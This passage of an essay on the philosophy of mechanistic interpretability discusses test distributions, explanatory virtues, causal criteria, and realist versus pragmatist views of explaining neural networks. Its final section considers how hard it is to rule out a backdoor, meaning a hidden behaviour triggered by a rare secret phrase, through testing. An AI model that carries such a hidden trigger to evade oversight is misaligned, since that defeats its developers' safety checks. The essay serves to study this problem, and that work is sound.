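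But the model's predictions for patients with asthma are accurate on its training data, so a test on those data does not reveal the problem. The training data also reflect the developers' decisions about what to collect, and anyone who uses the data as the test distribution accepts those decisions without examining them.

Another candidate is the inputs that the network will receive in use. Their frequencies are matters of fact, but they have to be predicted, and they can depend on the network itself. For example, attackers choose inputs that exploit its weaknesses, and if doctors use the pneumonia model to decide who gets intensive care, patients with asthma may lose the care that made them low-risk. Even a perfect forecast of these frequencies would supply only $p$. A failure that occurs once in a million cases has almost no weight in the average, even if it kills someone, unless people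 assign it a high $v$.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) nevertheless judges phenomena by their relevance to real use. It argues that there is little evidence that many widely studied deep learning phenomena occur in practical applications, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as isolated puzzles, each needing its own explanation. It accepts that studying them can still improve broader theories. This judgment of relevance is partly factual, so it could change for a given phenomenon if someone found it in an application.

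A test that gives equal weight to all possible inputs can depend almost entirely on meaningless ones, even though equal weighting seems neutral. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 levels. This allows $256^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{7398}$, nearly all of which look like television static. An explanation that accurately described how the network responds to static would therefore pass the test, even if it was wrong about how the network responds to images of dogs.

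Equal weight is also ambiguous when inputs vary continuously. Suppose brightness $x$ ranges from 0 to 1. If equal ranges of $x$ have equal weight, half of the weight lies below $x = 0.5$. If equal ranges of $x^2$ have equal weight, only a quarter lies there, so someone has to choose the scale. Requiring an explanation to be exact on every input avoids this choice, but for a large network it would probably exclude every explanation simple enough to use.

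The last candidate is to study the weights without using any inputs. But the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. Many neurons output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we multiply such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function. A large weight may also come from a neuron that is never active on the inputs anyone cares about. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the more general worry that individual weights may have no meaning.

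Methods of *parameter decomposition* look for meaning in groups of weights. They split the network's weights $\theta$ into components that add up to the original:

$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c.$$

Checking the sum requires no data, but infinitely many splits satisfy it. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, both from 2025, are methods for finding a split in which the network needs only a few components on any one input. Finding such a split requires running the network on a set of inputs. Two mechanisms that always work together on these inputs may end up in one component, just as French and legal text could share one feature in a sparse autoencoder. These methods change what researchers decompose, but their results still depend on the choice of data.

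### Why-questions and their contrasts

Each of these distributions suits some questions about a network better than others. Van Fraassen's account of why-questions in *The Scientific Image* helps to separate these questions. He says a why-question has a topic, a *contrast class* of alternatives to it, and a *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates contrasts with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A good answer is that nobody else was there if the alternative is that someone else ate it, or that Adam is watching his diet if the alternative is that he ate pie.

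Räz argues that contrasts for machine-learning models can concern the model or the data as well as the input. The pneumonia model shows how this changes the answer:

| Why did the model give this patient a low risk… | Relevant answer |
|---|---|
| rather than the higher risk it gives an otherwise identical patient without asthma? | It treats asthma as a sign of lower risk. |
| rather than the high risk predicted by a model from another hospital? | In its training data, patients with asthma received intensive care. |

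Both answers can be correct, and they are not rivals. Räz denies that every explanation needs a contrast. If a model is a simple formula with few variables, one can ask for the whole formula, which is an exact explanation short enough to use.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no restrictions on the relevance relation. For any two truths, we can define a relation that holds only between them, and the first then counts as an explanation of the second. The position of the planets at a man's birth could then explain the date of his death. The objection resembles Newman's reply to Russell.

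Interventions weaken this objection to the relevance argument because they restrict what can count as an answer, even when people's judgments determine the question. People can choose to ask about asthma, but the answer depends on what the model does when someone changes the asthma entry. Watson adopts three conditions from the philosopher James Woodward. An explanation must be at least approximately accurate, it must imply the outcome when its variables have the stated values, and some change to those values must produce a different outcome that the explanation correctly predicts. The phase of the moon can't explain a patient's score if the model gives the same score in every phase.

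According to Boge and Mosig, an explanation's success generally depends on the aims and interests of the people who give it and ask for it. They also argue that explanations of AI systems should be testable, as scientific explanations are. These two views fit together if the aims determine which predictions an explanation has to make and the tests determine whether those predictions are correct.

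### The cost of accepting a wrong explanation

Values also affect how much evidence researchers should demand. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. Let $q$ be the probability that an explanation is correct, $a$ the cost of accepting it if it is wrong, and $b$ the cost of rejecting it if it is right. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-q)a$, and rejecting has an expected cost of $qb$. Accepting is therefore the better choice if

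$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If wrongly accepting an explanation is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a probability just above 50% is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting an explanation of a medical model is 99 times as bad, the probability has to be above 99%.

This argument is separate from the one about relevance, because two researchers could agree about which inputs matter and still set different pass marks, or agree on the pass mark and weight the inputs differently.

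Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Interpretability researchers can similarly report a score for each kind of input. A hospital could then see that an explanation agrees with the model on only 60% of patients with asthma, and decide whether this is good enough. But researchers can't report a score for every kind, so they still have to decide which kinds to list. These reports also require known error rates, and Watson complains that the vast majority of methods for explaining models don't estimate any.

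### What is objective once the task is fixed

Explanation need not be a matter of taste, though the argument from omissions may make it seem so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once researchers have fixed the query distribution $\mu$, the admissible explanations $\mathcal{E}$ and the error measure $D$. The lowest expected error is then a fact about the network and the task, and researchers' preferences can't change it. Similarly, the best route between two cities depends on whether we want to save time or fuel, but once we have decided, we can still be wrong about which route is best.

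Someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm can still accept that the choice of features to explain depends on the explanation's purpose. A complete account of the algorithm might not depend on anyone's purposes, but a short account has to select from it. The paper adds that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm also needs a task that singles it out.

Choosing $\mathcal{E}$ involves judgment too, because different sets of features can predict the same labels. Ilyas and colleagues' networks could classify ordinary images from invisible patterns alone, and also after training on images that kept mainly the robust features. Researchers who admit only features that people can recognize should give their reasons, and it helps if others try different sets. Which features a given network relies on is a separate question that interventions can help answer.

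Räz sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations. An explanation may depend too much on the person who asks for it, or it may not be true. He thinks neither threat is fully avoidable, since explanations have to suit an audience and usually simplify. Researchers can limit the first by stating the task and the second by reporting the remaining error, so that readers can see what the researchers chose and how far the simplification departs from the network.

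A stated purpose also lets people criticize many choices of task on factual grounds. If a hospital wants to know whether the pneumonia model is safe to use with different admission rules, a test that gives almost no weight to patients with asthma is a bad one, and anyone can show this by working out what would happen to those patients. People may still disagree about the purpose. A manager may mainly want to know whether the model predicts the demand for beds, while a patient with asthma wants to know whether the hospital will send her home because of its prediction.

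## Choosing among explanations that all pass

More than one explanation can pass even when the task is fixed. In the hand-built XOR network, the OR and AND formulas pass the same tests, so anyone who wants to report only one needs a further rule for choosing it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a published case in which two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow personal preference.

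### Simplicity

A lookup table can match any behaviour, but a short explanation can match a complicated one only by using some regularity in it. A short explanation that passes is therefore less likely to have passed by accident.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. *Parsimony* counts the entities in an explanation. *Conciseness* is the explanation's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down for a reader with a given background theory. *Complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Sparse autoencoders usually rely on sparsity, a kind of parsimony that counts active features.

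The coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues used show how these measures can disagree. Suppose each image has one of three colours and one of three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common.

| | Six separate features | Nine combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per image | 2 | 1 |
| Bits per image if the code allows any two of the six features | $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ | $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ |
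| Bits per image if the code allows only one colour and one shape | $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ | $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ |
| Feature directions to store | 6 | 9 |

Sparsity favours the nine combinations. Description length counts the bits needed to store the list as well as the bits needed to encode each image, and the result depends on the code. If the code allows only one colour and one shape per image, both lists need the same number of bits per image, and the six features win because there are fewer directions to store. If the code allows any two of the six features, the six features need 0.74 bits more per image than the nine combinations. At 1,000 bits per direction, the nine combinations then give the shorter total description after about 4,100 images.

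According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, replacing sparsity with description length in sparse autoencoders avoided unwanted feature splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size, and made the feature-based explanation unique. The example suggests that this uniqueness holds only for a given code.

Which of the two XOR formulas is smaller likewise depends on the available gates. With AND, OR and NOT, the OR formula needs five gates and the AND formula needs four. If the only gates are OR and "but not", the OR formula becomes "($x_1$ but not $x_2$) or ($x_2$ but not $x_1$)", which has three gates. The AND formula becomes "($x_1$ or $x_2$) but not ($x_1$ and $x_2$)", with the labels of one variable swapped. It needs four gates, because "$x_1$ and $x_2$" is written as "$x_1$ but not ($x_1$ but not $x_2$)", which takes two.

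The usual reply is that general-purpose programming languages can simulate one another, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator. This helps when one explanation is far longer than the other, as a lookup table for millions of swaps would be, but not when they differ by one gate. Researchers could also agree on a language before they compare explanations. That would make the result reproducible, but it wouldn't show that the network is built from that language's gates.

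In the system with two copying nodes, the explanation that uses only A and the one that uses only B are equally long in any language that treats the nodes alike, because the system is symmetric. Exact symmetry is probably rare in trained networks, so one of two pathways will usually be slightly shorter to describe. That difference is not evidence that the other pathway is inactive.

### Explanatory virtues

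Simplicity is one of several properties that scientists value in a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect others from four traditions in philosophy of science and argue that, other things being equal, an explanation with more of them is more likely to be true.

From the Bayesian tradition they take accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the data), precision (how narrow its predictions are) and prior probability. They also measure *co-explanation*, how well an explanation accounts for several observations together:

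$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs, and always on the same half. An explanation that gives them a common source assigns a probability of 1/2 to both being active, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. The ratio is 2, so this explanation scores one bit of co-explanation when both are active, whereas one that treats the neurons as independent scores zero.

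Thomas Kuhn's list adds consistency, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, which means success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was formed. Karl Popper and David Deutsch contribute the requirements that an explanation be falsifiable and *hard to vary*. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves its score, which is its accuracy on a logarithmic scale minus its complexity. The last virtue is an appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations.

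They use the virtues to rate methods:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Simplifies the network, makes testable predictions | Gives no causal steps |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate and testable, one dictionary for many activations | Researchers can add features freely to improve the fit |
| Circuits | Causal and testable | Researchers usually explain each circuit separately, without general laws |
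| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Nobody knows how to get informative results for much larger models |

A *compact proof* uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but may take too long. A good explanation shows which calculations the proof can skip or approximate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees that took less computation to check. By this standard, an explanation is better than its rival if it gives a tighter guarantee with less computation.

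The XOR network is too small for this test to help. Running all four inputs already proves that its answers are correct, so neither formula offers a useful shortcut. Being hard to vary doesn't single out one explanation either, because two very different explanations can each be better than all their close variants.

We also can't tell from a method's good rating which of two circuits found by that method is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the virtues can conflict and that researchers may weigh them differently for different purposes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the virtues as legitimate limits on which explanations are admissible, or as prior probabilities over explanations, but points out that many incompatible circuits remain even when researchers require both accuracy and minimal size.

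### Stricter causal demands

Another approach is to make the tests stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove it. In the two-node system, A alone is sufficient but not necessary, and only the pair is both.

A stricter pair of criteria, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the work that found the IOI circuit in GPT-2, applies this idea to every part of a circuit. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the score on the task. The circuit is *complete* if, for every subset $K$ of its parts,

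$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model must have nearly the same effect. The circuit is *minimal* if every part makes a large difference after the removal of some set of other parts. The first criterion requires researchers to justify what they leave out, and the second what they keep. A alone is not complete, because without A the circuit is empty while the model still has B. But a circuit with 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so researchers can usually check only some of them. The criteria also pull against each other, and it isn't always possible to meet them all.

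A still stronger requirement is that an explanation account for every internal state. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it predicts both the output and the activations in each layer.

Both XOR formulas fall short of this. The hidden layer has four states, one for each input, but the OR formula's variables merge (0, 0) with (1, 1), and the AND formula's variables merge (0, 1) with (1, 0). An explanation that keeps all four states would have to describe the three neurons as they are, so it would not simplify the network.

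One could instead keep only the distinctions that affect what happens next. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes such a criterion from computational mechanics, a theory of how systems process information. Under this criterion, a valid explanation has the smallest set of states for which adding lower-level detail would not improve predictions of the system's future behaviour. If we apply this to the hidden layer and ask only about the output, the two states "the answer is 1" and "the answer is 0" are enough. That description is unique, but it doesn't show how the network computes XOR. The OR and AND formulas, with three states each, lie between the two extremes. Their omissions can be justified because the states they merge always have the same output.

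Sun and Toneva point out that causal abstraction is all or nothing in its strict form, which makes partial explanations hard to compare. A graded version of the demand does separate the two formulas. Suppose we use each formula's variables to make the best possible guess at the three activations, and let $q$ be the share of test inputs with exactly one true input. If the two inputs within each merged pair are equally common, the average squared error is

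$$0.75\,(1-q) \ \text{for the OR formula}, \qquad 0.5\,q \ \text{for the AND formula}.$$

When all four inputs are equally common, $q$ is one half, and the AND formula has the lower error, 0.25 against 0.375. When $q$ is above 0.6, the OR formula has the lower error. The stricter demand therefore favors one formula over the other, but which one depends on the test distribution.

### Usefulness

If several explanations still pass, one might choose whichever helps people do something, such as predict errors or change a model's behaviour. The "pragmatic vision" for interpretability, proposed in 2025, takes this approach. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarizes it as advice to choose proxy tasks where success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal, and to judge progress by results on those tasks.

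Practical tests can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in internal scores. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations well with features that look meaningful, but Wu, Arora and colleagues found in *AxBench* (2025) that even simple baselines steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. Judging explanations by their usefulness also fits the aim that some supporters of causal abstraction describe. Geiger, Harding and Icard say it picks out variables that people can use to control a system in terms they understand.

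*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* objects that success on a proxy is informative only if explanations that fail at the real goal would also fail on the proxy. In the network that outputs A when C is 0 and B when C is 1, "it outputs A" predicts the output perfectly as long as C stays at 0. A team that chose this explanation because it was useful there would be unprepared for inputs where C is 1. Whoever chooses the proxy therefore has to know which rival explanations it should exclude, which is the original problem.

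A tool can also be useful without showing what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes on every layer of BERT recognized the sentiment of film reviews much better than chance, but they weren't statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Someone can still use such a probe to sort reviews, but can't conclude much from it about what training added to BERT.

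A pragmatist can reply that researchers should use several proxies, compare against random networks, and keep the tasks close to the real goal. This works well when researchers can observe whether they have reached the goal, such as reducing wrong answers. It works less well when the goal is to show that a model has no hidden behaviour, because nobody can check that directly.

### Reporting every survivor

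Researchers can also decline to choose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class or, when the data are limited, a *confidence set* of explanations, constructed to include the best one in, say, 95% of repeated experiments.

When a test is pass-or-fail, researchers can keep every candidate explanation that answers all sampled questions correctly. A candidate that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of questions passes $n$ random ones with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of questions therefore has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 300. With 262,144 candidates, as in the exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues, some bad ones would pass 300 questions by luck. About 1,540 questions are enough to exclude, with 95% confidence, every candidate that is wrong on at least 1% of questions. Explanations that are right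 about every question will remain no matter how many questions researchers ask.

The Bayesian version gives each explanation a probability:

$$\pi(e \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid e)\,\pi(e).$$

When two explanations make the same predictions, only the prior $\pi(e)$ can favour one over the other, as with rival scientific theories. Reporting it lets readers see that the preference comes from the prior.

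The set of passing explanations can include only the candidates someone has listed, and nobody can list every explanation of a language model. A long list of circuits may also be useless to a reader. Researchers can help readers by reporting what all the passing explanations have in common and where they disagree. For the two-node system, tested only on ordinary outputs, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests reporting that either pathway is enough and that the data are consistent with both.

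Researchers also rarely state the assumptions behind their choice of explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audits papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result supports a causal claim. For example, inferring a mechanism from a swap assumes that the swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

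They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and a single coder rated them:

- None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none.
- None tested whether an assumption was false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis.
- Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately. Three did so with caveats.
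- Two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

Two coders then independently rated 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on assumptions in any paper, but an abstract can hardly show whether the main text has one. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

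Lin and Liu interpret the low agreement as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. It could equally reflect an unclear coding rule or the limits of reading only abstracts. The audit does show that influential papers in several branches of the field made causal claims without giving readers enough information to judge whether a rival explanation was still possible. It can't show how common this problem is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random.

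Lin and Liu propose that papers say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They want the main text to list the assumptions, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, so they want reviewers to look for real tests.

### Realists, pluralists and pragmatists

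How much a tie matters depends on what one thinks an explanation of a network is for.

| Attitude | View of a tie | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Realist: the network contains an explanation to extract | The evidence is incomplete, or at least one explanation is wrong | Two different algorithms both predict every layer's activations under every intervention |
| Pluralist: no single decomposition is the true one | Each explanation may be right for a different purpose | One decomposition is best for every purpose, and unrelated methods all arrive at it |
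| Pragmatist: an explanation is a tool | It is harmless if the explanations work equally well | Explanations chosen for usefulness keep failing in new conditions, while those chosen for internal accuracy keep working |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the realist view, which they call the *Explanatory View Hypothesis*. They argue that a network can perform well on new data only if it has learned some of the structure in the data, so its internal computations are an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They support this with Putnam's "no miracles" argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. They apply the argument first to the network, whose success suggests that its internal variables correspond to real things, and then to a researcher's explanation, which probably matches the network's own if it accurately predicts the activations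 in every layer.

Realists also conclude that the network's own explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. An explanation's success is a reason to believe that it captures something real, but not that no other explanation would succeed equally well. The XOR formulas don't refute realism, because each loses information about the hidden layer. But a realist who rejects both for this reason is left with a description of the three neurons, which is hardly an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. Realists can accept its argument and keep their position, but their evidence must single out the algorithm they claim to have found.

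Williams and colleagues, who defend the pluralist view, note that controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalizes and detecting deception may each call for a different decomposition. Sparse autoencoders learn different dictionaries in different training runs, as a pluralist would expect, though poor methods could also explain this. The features that reappear in nearly every run are some evidence for realism. A pluralist can still reject some explanations that pass the tests. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for behaviour typical of a particular algorithm, such as its pattern of errors on unusual inputs, which can rule out rival explanations.

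The attitudes overlap in practice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and goals, and that someone who needs a safety guarantee may require more precision than someone who wants to steer a model. They also admit that a network may rely on concepts that people can't understand. In that case an explanation could exist, as the realist claims, without anyone being able to use it.

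### What a safety claim requires

Suppose a developer claims that a model has no hidden behaviour, such as obeying a secret phrase. The developer doesn't need a unique explanation to support this claim. If every explanation that passes the tests implies that the model has no such behaviour, and at least one of them is right about how the model behaves, then the claim is true, even if the explanations disagree about other things. For instance, the OR and AND formulas support exactly the same claims about the XOR network's answers.

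Being the only explanation that passes isn't enough either. In the network with A, B and C, suppose a researcher considers only "it outputs A" and "it outputs B", and tests only inputs with C = 0. Only the first passes, and it wrongly implies that B never affects the output. If she also considers the full rule, it passes along with "it outputs A". This result is more informative than the single pass, because the two explanations disagree about inputs with C = 1, so she knows to test those next.

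It is still hard to find tests that leave only explanations that agree. Any explanation without a hidden behaviour has a rival that differs only by adding a response to some untested phrase. If the phrase occurs in one of every ten million inputs, a million random tests have only about a 10% chance of including it, so both explanations will usually survive. A proof that the model is right on at least 99.9% of inputs doesn't help, because the hidden behaviour could fall within the remaining 0.1%. Simplicity favours the explanation without the extra response, but it is a poor guide if someone may have planted the behaviour. To exclude the rival, researchers need tests aimed at likely triggers, or evidence from the weights that covers inputs they haven't run.

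Developers can also support some other safety claims without choosing a single explanation. If they want to remove a behaviour and can't tell whether node A alone, node B alone or the pair produces it, removing both nodes works in all three cases. But the claim that a model refuses a request because it recognizes harm depends on the reason for the refusal. Two explanations can predict exactly the same refusals and give different reasons for them, so the evidence has to establish the reason, even if it leaves the rest of the explanation open.
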